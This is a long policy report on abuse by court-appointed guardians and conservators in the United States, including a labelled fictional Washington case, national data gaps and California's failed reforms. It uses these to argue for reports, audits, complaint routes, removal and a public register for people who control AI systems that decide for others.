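# Guardianship abuse and the checks needed on those who control powerful AI

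## What does a guardian control, and who controls an AI that decides for others?

In adult guardianship, a court gives one person the power to make decisions for an adult whom the court judges unable to make them. The adult may have dementia, a brain injury, a serious mental illness or an intellectual disability. In the United States, each state writes its own guardianship law, and local courts apply it. The federal government neither regulates guardians nor directly supports them, according to *Guardianships* (2010), a report to the Senate from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

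A guardian's power is wide, and the person under it is badly placed to complain if it is misused. The guardian therefore has to report to the court, and the court must read the reports and step in when something is wrong. People who control artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now hold similar power when a system pays, schedules, chooses or refuses on someone else's behalf. The record of guardianship is one place to look for evidence of which kinds of supervision work.

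The terms vary by state. In this report, a guardian makes personal decisions for an adult, such as where she lives and which treatment she receives, and a conservator manages her money. One person can hold both posts. In California, the word "conservator" also covers personal decisions. The adult is called the ward, though newer statutes use longer phrases. A court may appoint a relative, a professional who charges fees, a nonprofit agency or a public agency.

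Guardians and conservators owe the ward a fiduciary duty, which means they must use their power over her interests loyally and carefully for her benefit. The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), the state's version of a 2017 model law, requires a guardian to first try to make the decision the ward would have made, based on what she has said, valued and done. The guardian may decide by her best interests instead only when nobody can tell what she would have chosen, or when her choice would do her unreasonable harm. A conservator must invest as a prudent investor would. If he sells the ward's car to his own brother, a court can undo the sale unless it approved the deal beforehand.

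A conservator's bond is a promise by a surety, usually an insurance company, to cover the ward's losses up to a fixed sum if the conservator breaks his duty.

### What a ward can lose

Anyone who faces a guardianship petition in Washington State receives a notice, in at least sixteen-point type, of the rights a judge could take away. The state legislature prescribes the wording, which lists the rights to marry or divorce, vote or hold office, sign a contract or make a will, appoint someone to act for them, sue other than through a guardian, drive, buy or sell property, accept or refuse medical treatment, choose who looks after them, and make decisions about their social life.

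In 2010 GAO listed voting among the rights that a ward typically loses, but states differ. In Washington a ward keeps the right to vote unless the judge finds that she cannot communicate, even with help, a specific desire to take part in voting. She also keeps the right to marry unless the judge gives findings for removing it. If a ward who has lost the right to contract makes a contract anyway, such as ordering a new roof, it binds the other party but not her.

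A guardian gains only some of the powers the ward loses. Washington State law lets a guardian choose where the ward lives and consent to her treatment, but he cannot agree to electroconvulsive therapy or psychosurgery without a court order from the past thirty days. He can move her permanently to a home that restricts her visitors or her freedom to leave only if the plan he filed with the court provides for the move, the court authorises it, or he gives fourteen days' notice and nobody objects. A conservator may invest, borrow, pay bills and settle claims without asking anyone. He ordinarily needs the court's specific approval to give away anything of more than trivial value, sell the ward's house or change her will.

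### One case, from petition to final account

Ruth Dahl is fictional, but the rules that apply to her case are real. She is 81 and lives alone in Port Angeles, Washington. She has a house worth $380,000, savings of $240,000, and pensions that pay $2,900 a month. She has dementia, has stopped paying her bills, and has twice sent money to phone scammers. On 24 August 2026, her son Paul asks the superior court, the county's main trial court, to make him her guardian and conservator.

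Filing costs Paul $290, according to Clallam County's *Superior Court Clerk's Fee Schedule* (2025), but there would be no fee if Ruth owned less than $3,000. In the petition, he must explain why she needs a guardian and why a milder arrangement, such as a power of attorney, would not be enough. Someone must hand her a copy in person within five court days. If Paul hires a lawyer and the resulting order benefits Ruth, the lawyer can ask the court to be paid from her money.

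The judge now appoints a court visitor with relevant training. The visitor explains the petition to Ruth, asks what she thinks of it and of Paul, looks at her home, talks to her doctor, and files a recommendation at least fifteen days before the hearing. A clinician also examines her. Ruth pays the visitor's fee unless that would cause her substantial hardship, in which case the county pays. The judge may shift the cost to Paul, and must do so if his petition is frivolous.

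Ruth tells the visitor that she does not want a guardian. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5837* (2026), in effect since 11 June 2026, requires the court to appoint a lawyer for her on that objection alone if she has none. Before then, a judge could generally choose whether to appoint one for a person who could afford to hire a lawyer. The lawyer must argue for what Ruth wants, as far as that can be determined, rather than what the lawyer thinks is good for her. Ruth pays the lawyer if she can afford to. If she has the money but cannot access it, the public pays first and the court may order her to repay it.

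The hearing takes place on 15 October, within the sixty-day limit. Ruth attends and has the right to question the visitor, call witnesses and ask for a jury. The judge must find by clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above "more likely than not", that nothing less restrictive would meet her needs. The judge finds this, explains why limited powers would not be enough, and appoints Paul guardian and conservator with full powers, though Ruth keeps her right to vote.

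Paul must supply the bond before he can get letters of office, the certificate that proves his authority to a bank or a hospital. The Washington State Legislature sets the amount by a formula, which adds the capital value of the estate to the income expected before the next account, then subtracts whatever the conservator cannot sell or spend without a court order. The house is excluded because Paul needs the court's permission to sell it. If Ruth's bank agrees not to release $150,000 of her savings without a court order, the bond is the remaining $90,000 plus a year's income of $34,800, or $124,800. Ruth pays the premium because it is a cost of running the estate. A judge who thinks a bond is unnecessary may excuse a family member from it, but generally not a paid professional.

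Almost any other lawsuit would be over at this point. After awarding damages for a broken contract, for example, a judge closes the file. In *Summary of the Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, a review for the US Department of Justice, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) describe the appointment of a guardian as "only the beginning of the case". Their best estimate is that about 1.3 million such cases are open. The hearing settled what Ruth can and cannot do, but the court has to watch Paul to learn how he behaves once he has her money.

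Within thirty days Paul must give Ruth a written statement of her rights, including the right to ask the court to replace him. By 13 January 2027, ninety days after the appointment, he must file the inventory, a sworn list of everything she owns. A plan for her care and a budget that includes the fees he means to charge are due by the same date.

After that, Paul reports regularly to the superior court, which monitors the case and decides whether a guardian reports every one, two or three years, according to Washington Courts' public page *Guardianship*. Ruth's judge requires reports every year. Paul's annual account lists what came into and went out of her estate, with recent bank statements where he can get them. His report as guardian covers her health, the dates of his visits, how far she took part in decisions, and anything of value that he or his close family received from people who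 sell her goods or services. Both are due by 13 January 2028, and the judge must review them by 12 February, sixteen months after the appointment.

Ruth receives copies and may object. If the judge approves a report, the court will presume it accurate on every matter that Paul adequately disclosed, until someone proves otherwise. His first letters as guardian expire in April 2028 under the date rule the Washington State Legislature added in 2026, and he will then need new ones. The court must review each report, but under the statute any requirement to set up a monitoring programme depends on the legislature funding it.

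Paul may charge Ruth for his time, and he takes the money from her savings once the court approves the amount. If she asks the court to end the guardianship and Paul opposes her request, Washington law allows the judge to make her pay him for that too, to the extent that his opposition was reasonably necessary to protect her.

Replacing Paul would not end the case, because a successor would take over his powers. The case ends when Ruth dies or a judge ends it. If she presents enough evidence to show, if no one rebuts it, that she no longer needs a guardian, the judge must restore her rights unless someone proves that the grounds for guardianship still exist. If she dies in 2031, still a ward, Paul gives her will to the court and files a final account, and her estate pays any fee the court allows him for that work. Once the judge approves the account after a hearing, the people who had notice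 of it can no longer sue him over anything he adequately disclosed in it.

### Who controls an AI that decides for others

An AI controller is a person or organisation that can set, change or stop what an AI does when it decides on other people's behalf. An AI may have more than one controller.

A daughter might set up an AI assistant for her father, who has dementia, and choose whether it may turn away telephone callers, reorder his pills, pay his bills, or tell her where he has been. The assistant then decides for him, but she can change its settings or switch it off, and the company that sells it can change it too. Unless she is also his guardian, no court expects a report from her, and probably only someone like a brother or a visiting nurse would notice a problem.

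In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of imagined AI assistants to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and the relative who looked after them. The pairs saw the benefits but worried about the assistant's role and its access to personal information. The researchers give the example of someone who accepts help with medical matters but not with money, and say an assistant would overstep if it began to handle that person's finances. People in the early stages of decline also suggested that an assistant that knew them well might argue for their wishes once they no longer could. The study was small, and participants were reacting to drawings, not to experience of living with such an assistant.

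A state agency is a controller on a larger scale when it uses software to decide who gets a disability payment or how many hours of home care a person receives. It decides for applicants and recipients, who did not choose the software and may not know it exists. Agency officials can change the rules the software applies, though they may need a contractor to alter the code. The agency's auditors, the legislature, and the hearing officers and judges who take appeals from people who have lost benefits may share the monitoring.

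The developer of a general assistant controls a system that millions of people use to fill in forms, compare offers, answer letters and book appointments. The assistant decides for those users whenever it acts without asking them first. Businesses that build products on it can adjust it within limits, but the developer can change its behaviour for everyone in a single update. The company's own staff do much of the monitoring. Outside testers depend on the company for access, while regulators can demand only the information the law entitles them to. Some legal scholars argue that such a company owes its users a fiduciary duty, but others disagree.

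### Four checks

Paul, the daughter, the agency and the developer are all overseers because each has the power to decide for others. A monitor is a court, agency or auditor whose job is to check an overseer.

Teaster and colleagues interviewed experts in state court offices and found that courts learn of possible abuse in four main ways: guardians' own reports and accounts, complaints, adult protective services (the public offices that investigate harm to vulnerable adults), and court visitors. Courts also need a way to act on what they learn. The table sorts the checks by the failure each should catch.

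| Check | In a guardianship | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | The guardian or conservator files an inventory, an annual account and a report on the ward | Spending or care that departs from the plan; an overseer who goes silent |
| Audits | Someone independent compares those filings with bank records, receipts and the ward's actual condition | False or incomplete reports |
| Voice | The ward, or someone on her side, can reach a person with power to act | Neglect, isolation, and decisions against her wishes that no account records |
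| Removal | The court replaces the guardian or returns the power to the ward | Abuse that continues after the monitor knows of it |

Suppose Paul pays himself $600 a month without approval and enters it as home repairs. His annual account will list $7,200 of repairs, and a clerk who checks only the arithmetic will pass it. An auditor who asks for the invoices will find none. Ruth or a neighbour could tell a visitor that no workman has come to the house since spring. Even then, the payments can go on until a judge orders Paul to stop or replaces him.

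## How common is abuse by guardians?

Nobody knows how many guardians in the United States steal from their wards, neglect them or injure them. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many adults are under guardianship and how many of them a guardian has abused, and no public body can supply either number. The partial evidence leaves no doubt that some guardians seriously abuse their wards, but it cannot show whether one in ten does or one in a thousand.

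### How many wards are there?

In *Guardianship: Few Safeguards* (1987), the Associated Press estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 elderly people were under guardianship. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that helps courts with administration, later gave much higher estimates of 1.5 million adults in 2011 and 1.3 million open cases in 2016. The National Center on Elder Abuse cites both in *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*.

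The drop between the 2011 and 2016 figures is probably not meaningful. The 2011 figure was a projection from the four states that could separate adult guardianships from their other cases, and it left out conservatorships. It came with a warning that the true total might be anywhere from under 1 million to over 3 million. The 2016 figure, which Teaster and colleagues adopt, also rests on uneven reports from selected states. Hardig (2023), writing for the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, gives "nearly two million" and credits Bloomberg Law.

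Courts struggle to count guardianships partly because their record systems are suited to cases that end. For *Scan of the Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data Landscape* (2023), Teaster, Wood and colleagues interviewed court staff and other experts in 16 states. One interviewee said courts in their state mark a guardianship "closed" once the judge appoints the guardian, because the state rates judges on how quickly they dispose of cases. Under that practice, Ruth Dahl's case would drop out of the count on the day the court's duty to monitor Paul began. In another state, the year's figures include a guardianship only if the court has scheduled another hearing.

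Some states have improved. Respondents from at least 14 told the same researchers that their courts could readily produce a total, whereas a Senate committee had found in 2018 that very few could. But of the more than 200 people the researchers invited, only 34, from 20 states, answered any of the questions. Officials with good data may also have been more likely to reply, so the survey is weak evidence about the other 30 states.

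In September 2025 there was still no national count of adults under guardianship. *Adult Guardianship* (2025), published that month by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, lists that number first among its unanswered questions. The corporation has since built an online tool, *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* (2025), that shows how many cases reached each state's courts from 2016 to 2023, for the states and years that reported.

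Filings are a poor substitute for a count of wards because the number of wards also depends on how long guardianships last. State courts received about 176,000 new cases in 2015. If filings continued at that rate and judges granted every petition, there would be 880,000 wards at any one time if the average guardianship lasted five years, and 1.76 million if it lasted ten. The length of guardianships is also on the corporation's list of questions.

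### How does abuse come to light?

The number of abused wards is even harder to find. None of the state experts whom Teaster and colleagues consulted could count confirmed cases of abuse by guardians, even in states with good computer systems and active monitoring. Someone would have to open each case file to find the details.

Much abuse probably goes unrecorded. Teaster and colleagues found weaknesses in all four ways that courts learn of it. Guardians may not file reports, and courts may not read the ones they get. Most states have no formal complaint process, and courts generally do not log complaints in a database. Most states also have no programme for visiting people who already have a guardian. Protective services offices differ in how much they tell the courts. States also have no uniform definition of whom these offices serve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adult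 Protective Services* (2026).

These bodies can also wait for one another to act. A protective services office may leave a guardian alone because it assumes the court is dealing with him. The court may not refer the case to anyone, and the police may treat it as a civil matter.

None of the four routes exposed the abuse in a Kansas case that GAO examined for its 2010 report. A social worker and his wife ran an unlicensed group home for about twenty people with severe mental illness, and he was the court-appointed guardian of at least one of them. For almost two decades, the couple forced residents into sexual acts and billed Medicare for the acts as therapy. The husband never filed the accounts the court required. The abuse came out because children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. The judge who sentenced the wife was convinced that the home would otherwise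 still have been in business.

People who look for abuse define it differently. A prosecutor counts crimes, a protective services office counts reports it has substantiated, and a licensing body counts breaches of its practice standards. A 2018 study for the National Center for State Courts examined 139 Minnesota conservatorships in which the state's auditors had recorded a "concern of loss", the worst of four grades. A court had convicted only one professional conservator of financial exploitation. When the researchers also counted criminal charges, judges' findings of loss, orders to repay and voluntary repayments, the number rose to 31. Neither figure gives a rate for Minnesota, because the auditors had already selected these accounts as worrying.

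In a 2014 survey of state courts for a federal agency, two-thirds of respondents said their court had acted against at least one guardian for serious misconduct or failure in the previous three years. The survey has a similar gap because it counts a court with fifty wards the same as one with five thousand.

In *Elder Abuse* (2016), GAO concluded that the extent of abuse by guardians was unknown. Court officials in six states could not give its investigators reliable figures, and the report described eight closed cases purely as illustrations. GAO hoped that a new federal database, the National Adult Maltreatment Reporting System, would help. It reported that the system, built on records from protective services, would be able to identify cases involving a guardian. When Teaster and colleagues reviewed the system about six years later, fewer than half the states were submitting data on who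 had committed the abuse, and it still could not capture abuse by guardians.

### What did a random sample of files show?

AP came closest to a representative picture by examining more than 2,200 court files, chosen at random from all fifty states and the District of Columbia. The table combines results from its main story and a companion story, *Minnie Monoff Didn't Want Protection; She Wanted Freedom* (1987).

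| What was missing | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Any report on the ward's health or well-being | 84% |
| The ward's presence at the hearing | 49% |
| One or more complete annual accounts | 48% |
| A lawyer for the ward | 44% |
| Medical evidence | 34% |
| Any sign that a hearing took place | 25% |
| Any report or account after the appointment | 13% |

Random selection stops reporters from choosing the worst files, but AP measured paperwork, which is only a rough indicator of abuse. In Ada County, Idaho, a clerk and a reporter pulled twelve files that contained only the order granting guardianship. In all twelve, the ward had died and nobody had closed the case. Pennsylvania did not require annual accounts, so a missing one there may not have broken any rule.

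Theft can also occur when the file is complete. Judges in San Diego routinely approved the annual accounts of a lawyer who was taking hundreds of thousands of dollars from his ward, and a friend became suspicious only after the ward died. The 48% figure measures how often a court could not have checked on the money even if it had wanted to, so the rate of abuse could be higher or lower.

Two other figures in the AP stories look more like measures of abuse. More than 4% of the files recorded gifts from the ward's money, including some that guardians made to themselves, but judges usually approved such spending. A lawyer for a company that sold guardianship bonds said the company had a 20% "loss rate" on them. This probably means that it paid claims equal to 20% of premiums, rather than that one guardian in five stole, since insurers commonly use such phrases that way.

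AP also wrote that most guardianships are properly administered. That may well be true, but its survey could not establish it because 13% of the files had no entries after the first day. The survey is also nearly forty years old, and many states have since rewritten their laws. However, a more recent Texas review found that 40% of cases lacked current required reports.

### When the court itself does the harm

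AP's figures are stronger evidence about the courts than about guardians. Teaster and colleagues distinguish abuse by a guardian, meaning harmful acts by the person or agency the court appointed, from "systemic guardianship abuse". Courts commit systemic abuse when they impose guardianship without a lawyer for the adult, take away more rights than necessary, or fail to monitor the guardian.

Minnie Monoff, 82, had recovered from a stroke and gone home when the friend who was her guardian obtained an emergency order. A nurse sedated her, and the county sheriff took her to a nursing home. Her court-appointed lawyer had waived the hearing without speaking to her. The friend said Monoff had locked herself in the house and would not come out. The lawyer said he had worried about her in the summer heat. Monoff pleaded for five weeks before getting the guardianship overturned.

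AP called her case rare, and by its account nobody stole from her. A count of guardians' crimes or of stolen money would leave her out, although she lost her home and her liberty for those weeks. The absence of a lawyer in 44% of files is direct evidence of this kind of harm, because deciding such a case without one is part of the failure that Teaster and colleagues describe. Some absences from hearings had innocent explanations, such as the ward being unconscious. Even so, nearly half is a large share for a proceeding that can remove most of a person's legal rights.

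### What twenty proven cases can and cannot show

In 2010, GAO took the opposite approach to AP's and looked for proven abuse. Its investigators searched for closed cases from the previous fifteen years that had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability. They favoured cases involving professional guardians, agencies with several wards, or large losses caused by relatives. In the twenty cases they chose, from 15 states and the District of Columbia, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims.

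A few cases make up a large share of those totals. One Alaska agency accounts for at least 78 of the victims, and the Kansas home and a county office in California account for 20 each. A Colorado accountant took $2 million from a 101-year-old woman.

GAO also asked how each guardian had got away with it, and some cases showed more than one failure.

- **Screening, in 6 cases.** An Iowa court appointed an accountant to manage an estate worth hundreds of thousands of dollars five years after the federal government had filed a $25,783 tax lien against him.
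- **Oversight, in 12 cases.** A Colorado conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years. Court examiners told the family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with it.
- **Communication, in 11 cases.** The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped paying a ward's benefits to a North Carolina guardian who had missed two annual accounts, then resumed when he filed them. It never told the local court. He took $332,730 over fourteen years.

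These findings don't give a rate of abuse. Dividing 158 victims by 1.3 million open cases gives about one in 8,200, but the result is meaningless because GAO stopped at twenty cases and could have chosen more. The findings also don't show that 60% of abuse follows from poor oversight, because GAO did not examine a matching group of honest guardians. Courts may have failed to oversee many of them too, as AP's randomly selected files suggest.

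The investigators had also gathered hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia. GAO cautioned that allegations are not proof, and that their coming from many states did not show that abuse was widespread. The number of allegations also depended on who kept records, since one lawyer supplied information on more than 300 alleged cases.

Finally, GAO tested how states certify guardians. Thirteen states had certification programmes, and investigators picked the ones in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina, which required neither fingerprint checks nor lengthy training. They invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, and the other using a dead person's Social Security number. Both became certified in New York and North Carolina and met the requirements in Illinois and Nevada. GAO had chosen lenient programmes, and no judge gave either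 applicant a ward, so the test shows only that those four programmes could pass an impostor, not that impostors were becoming guardians.

### Are guardians worse than other people with control of someone's money?

A person who can still make her own decisions can sign a power of attorney, which names an agent to act for her. No court appoints the agent, and courts usually don't monitor him. In *Scan of the Legal, Policy, and Practice Context and Considerations* (2023), Teaster, Wood and colleagues report that financial exploitation occurs more often through misuse of powers of attorney than through guardianship.

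Over ten months, a study of protective services in selected counties of six states found substantiated reports against 102 people who made decisions for older adults living in the community. Ninety were agents under powers of attorney, seven received federal benefits on the person's behalf, and five were guardians.

The study shows that a reform aimed only at guardians would miss most of the cases these offices substantiate. It does not show that a ward is safer than someone with an agent, because nobody counted how many older people in those counties had a guardian or an agent. If eighteen times as many had an agent as had a guardian, the ninety-to-five split would mean the two rates were equal. Protective services may also have overlooked some guardians because they assumed a court was watching them.

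The same caution applies to whether relatives or professionals are the greater danger. News stories and advocacy groups often concentrate on professionals, but some court officials told Teaster and colleagues that most of the potential frauds investigated involved family guardians. The researchers also read appeal-court decisions from 2015 to 2021 and found only one private professional guardian among 91 cases of noncriminal misconduct. About three-quarters of the guardians in AP's sample were relatives, so relatives would make up most offenders even if they were no more likely to offend. But a dishonest professional can harm many more people. AP found some with 100, 300 and 400 wards.

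### What would a register of AI systems need to record?

An AI controller may know of no harm only because nobody has checked for it, just as a court that has never counted its wards cannot know what share of them are abused. Having no count of harm is not evidence of safety, and a low count may be the result of poor detection.

Imagine two state agencies that each use software to set home-care hours for 10,000 disabled people. The first agency's software wrongly cuts the hours of 500 people, and the agency discovers 25 of the errors. The second's wrongly cuts the hours of 100 people, and the agency discovers 80. Judged by discovered errors, the second agency looks about three times as bad, although it has harmed a fifth as many people.

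A public register could make such comparisons possible if it recorded the right facts. Teaster and colleagues list dozens that a court could record, from the first petition for guardianship to the restoration of rights. The National Center for State Courts advises courts to keep historical records so that later entries do not erase earlier ones. A similar register for AI that decides for others might have these core entries.

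| Entry in the register | Gap in guardianship records that it answers |
|---|---|
| Every organisation that can set, change or stop the system | Lists of certified guardians often omit relatives |
| The number of people it decides for now, and how many joined or left each year | Courts count filings, or mark cases closed on appointment |
| What it may decide without asking, with the date of each change | Old orders and amounts are hard to recover |
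| Each complaint, who reviewed it and the result | Few courts log complaints |
| Reversed decisions, repayments, and any suspension or change of controller | Most states cannot total removals or prosecutions |
| The definition of harm behind each figure | Courts, police and protective services count different things |

These entries would supply the denominator, but complaints and reversals would still miss people who never noticed an error. The register would therefore also need the results of checks on a random sample of decisions, including how many were examined and how many were wrong. If an independent reviewer examined 400 of the first agency's 10,000 cases and found 20 wrongful cuts, the best estimate would be 5%, or 500 people. The usual margin of error would put the true figure between roughly 300 and 700. The estimate would be imprecise, but much closer to the true figure than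 the 25 errors the agency found itself.

Court officials objected that fuller guardianship records would take staff time to report and that records of unproven complaints can expose private matters. Both objections would also apply to a register of AI systems, but the register could meet much of the second by publishing totals without names. If a daughter sets up an AI assistant for her father, the company that sells it could register it and state how many households use it, so the family would not have to register.

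## Why did courts and regulators fail to stop known abuse?

A register can help a monitor find harm, but the monitor still has to act on it. In several California cases, a judge or a licensing agency had important facts for years and let the payments continue. The state's legislature has passed two major conservatorship reforms since 2005, both after press reports of abuse, but in 2026 reporters found much the same failures.

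### What the Los Angeles Times found in 2005

*Guardians for Profit* was a November 2005 newspaper series by Robin Fields, Evelyn Larrubia and Jack Leonard. According to *Calif. conservators profit from vulnerable seniors*, a summary by the association Investigative Reporters and Editors, the three examined records of more than 2,400 cases that professional conservators had handled since 1997. Judges had placed more than 500 elderly people under for-profit conservators without their consent, at hearings that lasted minutes.

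Emmeline Frey was 93 and had dementia when a San Diego court appointed a professional conservator to manage her $1 million estate. The conservator hired her own son, a former car salesman, as financial adviser and gave him $500,000 of Frey's money to invest. He collected commissions and lost $100,000. *Better Protection for Our Most Vulnerable Adults*, a paper Tom Clark wrote for the state Assembly's Judiciary Committee in December 2005, also reports that court staff had told the presiding probate judge about the investments. The judge reportedly did nothing. He later said that he did not remember the case and that he "probably missed some things". By his account, he handled as many as 100 cases a day, which would leave less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

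The judge's excuse was probably true. In Los Angeles County, petitions had risen by 38% in a decade, while the number of court investigators (California's term for court visitors) had not changed. Ten investigators handled more than 1,400 new cases in a year. In San Diego, nearly 1,400 elderly wards were overdue for a visit, and about 900 of them had not had one for three years. Clark was most struck that the courts had approved the transactions in the newspaper's worst examples, apparently after little more than a glance at the paperwork.

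California already had a second check, a statewide register that professional conservators had been required to join since 1999. Courts were supposed to consult the register before appointing a conservator and report terminations to it, but some did neither. The state might also have had a licensing system, but in 1996 Governor Pete Wilson vetoed a weakened version of a licensing bill, saying it added nothing to existing law. Clark takes "existing law" to mean the courts' duty to supervise. If so, Wilson rejected another monitor because the courts already had a duty to supervise, even though they were not carrying it out.

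Practitioners thought the series unfair. The article *Crisis in Conservatorships* calls it sensationalistic and flawed because it did not weigh the outrages against the thousands of cases that courts handle well, though the article grants that the courts had failed in some. That is a good objection to any claim about how common abuse was, but it has less force against the San Diego finding, which came from a count of overdue visits rather than from individual stories.

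### A reform without money

Legislators responded in 2006 by passing four bills, together called the Omnibus Conservatorship and Guardianship Reform Act. Court investigators now had to speak to relatives before the first hearing, interview each ward six months after the appointment and every year after that, and report on the ward's care, home and finances. Conservators had to supply more documents with their accounts.

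Daniel Pone, a lawyer for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, had warned against rules that would overburden courts, cost wards money or penalise honest conservators, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Elder Care Reforms OKd* (2006). By June the reform bills faced little opposition but had no funding. They could cost more than $25 million, according to the newspaper's *Conservator Reform Faces a Tough Road* (2006), and supporters had not persuaded the governor or senior legislators of either party to provide the money.

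The bills passed anyway. The state budget for 2007–08 at first included $17.4 million for the extra court staff, or about $530 for each of the state's roughly 33,000 conservatorships, but the final version left it out, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Role of the Courts in Protecting California's Increasing Aging and Dependent Adult Population* (2015). Courts had to do the new work with their existing staff. A task force appointed by the state's chief justice made 85 recommendations in 2007. A year later, 28 were still under review, and the task force named lack of money as the main obstacle to them.

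In 2011, after the recession, the legislature suspended every duty the 2006 act had placed on the superior courts until it funded those duties. The yearly visit stayed in the law, but a later clause excused the courts from making it. When the investigators' association surveyed its members in 2015, 17 courts replied. Only three made the six-month or annual visits, one of them with help from student interns. All 17 were struggling with their workload, and most had a backlog of legally required reviews, some of them several years long.

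The other half of the reform was a licensing agency, the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, which opened in July 2007. A "professional fiduciary" is someone who manages the affairs of two or more unrelated people as a conservator, as a trustee or under a power of attorney. Relatives need no licence. Licence fees fund the bureau. The state had expected about 800 people to apply, but only 86 held a licence in the first year. Within a few years the chief had resigned and the staff had shrunk from four people to one half-time employee. The bureau's own list of disciplinary actions has none for 2008, 2009 or 2010.

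By February 2015 the bureau had received 606 complaints and revoked three licences. It had audited licensees once, to check whether about 35 of them had completed their yearly training hours.

The number of complaints an oversight agency receives is a poor guide to whether it has enough staff. The Senate committee gives an example from a related service, the ombudsmen who investigate complaints in California's nursing homes. After Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger cut their budget by almost half in 2008, they received fewer complaints, reportedly because professionals required to report abuse knew that the ombudsmen could no longer visit as often.

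### The second attempt

The case of the singer Britney Spears revived attention to the subject. Her father had controlled her money and medical decisions since 2008, while she toured and made records, and by 2021 her fans had turned her case into a national cause. That June the Senate committee took up a new bill. Its staff wrote in *AB 1194 (Low)* (2021) that abuses from before 2006 could still be occurring and that courts might lack the resources to detect them. The version before the committee would have made the suspended duties binding by removing the funding conditions. Staff described this as "low-hanging fruit", though they expected it to cost more than the $23 million estimated in 2006. They also noted that the Senate's appropriations committee had removed similar provisions from another bill.

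The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1194* (2021), which the governor signed in September, requires a court that fines, suspends or removes a professional fiduciary to report that action to the bureau. The last paragraph of the same section kept the condition that courts need not report until the legislature appropriates money for this duty. A year later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2022) observed that many of the law's measures remained unfunded. The reporting duty was still unfunded in August 2026.

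The bureau's own new duties to investigate and punish carried no such condition. The bureau estimated in its *Sunset Review Report 2023* (2023) that these duties required another $371,000 a year for staff, plus legal and expert costs. Its entire spending limit at the time was $1,050,000.

Some lawyers doubted that AB 1194 was needed. *Legislation by Anecdote* (2021), a talk for a county bar association, traced the law to Britney Spears, a film about a crooked guardian and a rehash of the 2005 articles. A legislature that learns about conservatorship from scandals may well misjudge how often conservatorships go wrong. AB 1194 ordered a study of how well courts protect wards, but the Judicial Council of California says the deadline has moved from January 2024 to January 2027. CEJC's *Conservatorship Study* describes a plan by the coalition that won the contract to review at least 2,000 case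 files. The legislature therefore rewrote the law more than five years before the study was due.

### Angelique Friend and her husband's company

Angelique Friend, a licensed fiduciary since 2009, is one of the main private conservators in Ventura County, next to Los Angeles. In 2019 she married David Esquibias, a lawyer who had already represented her in her work as a conservator. The same year he founded Townsgate In-Home Services, which sends carers to people's homes. Friend then hired Townsgate for her wards, and in four cases she also hired Esquibias as her lawyer, both at the wards' expense.

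In *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company* (2026), Byrhonda Lyons of the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters found six cases with public files in which Friend had used Townsgate. From 2019 to 2025, the couple took in about $3 million from those cases, $2.7 million of it through the company.

| Ward | Paid to Townsgate | What the court knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Grace Brown | $873,000 | The judge noted that at least $583,000 lacked prior approval, then approved it |
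| Molly Cooper | Nearly $680,000 | The couple disclosed their tie to the company only after she died |
| James Mabry | $550,000 | The judge heard an objection in 2022 and saw no problem |
| Mary Jane Vind | Nearly $400,000 | The judge asked in 2023 for proof that no alternative was available |
| Lester Moore | $145,000 | Friend's filings did not disclose the tie |
| Esperanza Moore | $64,000 | The judge noted the lack of prior approval, then approved the payments |

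California's court rules forbid a conservator from hiring relatives for profit when other providers are reasonably available. A judge may allow it if the conservator discloses the relationship and the arrangement is in the ward's best interest. The bureau's stricter code forbids even the reasonable appearance of a conflict of interest.

Judge Roger Lund was willing to allow it. James Mabry's daughter, Kristin Tranquada, had her father's lawyer raise the matter at a hearing in April 2022. Esquibias said the failure to disclose was an oversight. Lund recalled that the company charged the market rate or slightly less, "and that is sufficient for the Court".

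A ward's bill depends on how many hours of care the conservator buys and when the conservator decides she should move out of her house, as well as on the hourly rate. Mary Jane Vind paid Townsgate about $25,000 a month for sixteen months before Friend moved her to a nursing home that cost $7,500 a month. A judge cannot tell from a low hourly rate whether the months of home care served Vind or the company. They may have served both, since many people would pay a great deal to stay at home. Molly Cooper's son told CalMatters he was happy that his mother had stayed at home until she died, although he had not known who owned the company.

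In January 2024, Lund wrote in a tentative ruling (a judge's provisional view before a hearing) that the payments to Townsgate had severely depleted Grace Brown's funds. The payments had used up nearly 80% of her $1.1 million, and he wanted to discuss making Friend repay some of the money. After the hearing, he signed an order that approved everything and did not mention repayment. Why he changed his mind is unknown, because Ventura County had stopped requiring transcripts of probate hearings in 2022. Two months later, he issued a tentative ruling telling Friend to stop using Townsgate for Mabry, who by then lived in a care home and no longer needed it.

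Relatives complained to the court and to the bureau. Carole Herman, an advocate for the elderly who had helped start the bureau, filed a complaint in 2023 about Friend's connection to Townsgate. The bureau has not reported any response and says any pending complaint is confidential.

Friend says she disclosed the relationship, obtained the court's approval and acted in her clients' interests. CalMatters found two cases in which she did not tell the court that her husband owned the company. She and Esquibias had also declared that she was not the company's agent, officer or employee, but state licensing records show she had signed a pledge to represent it during opening hours. Friend describes her help as informal and unpaid. Robert Baskin, whose law firm represented at least two of the wards, saw no conflict as long as the court knew and approved, and he praised the company's work.

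### Donna Bogdanovich and the complaints that went nowhere

While Friend's dealings were largely in the open, Donna Bogdanovich hid hers, but the agency that licensed her had warnings almost from the start. In 2012, Bruce Knopf chose her to manage a trust for his disabled brother Vinyasi, who uses one name, because she had a state licence. Vinyasi was not a ward, but her power over his money was similar to a conservator's.

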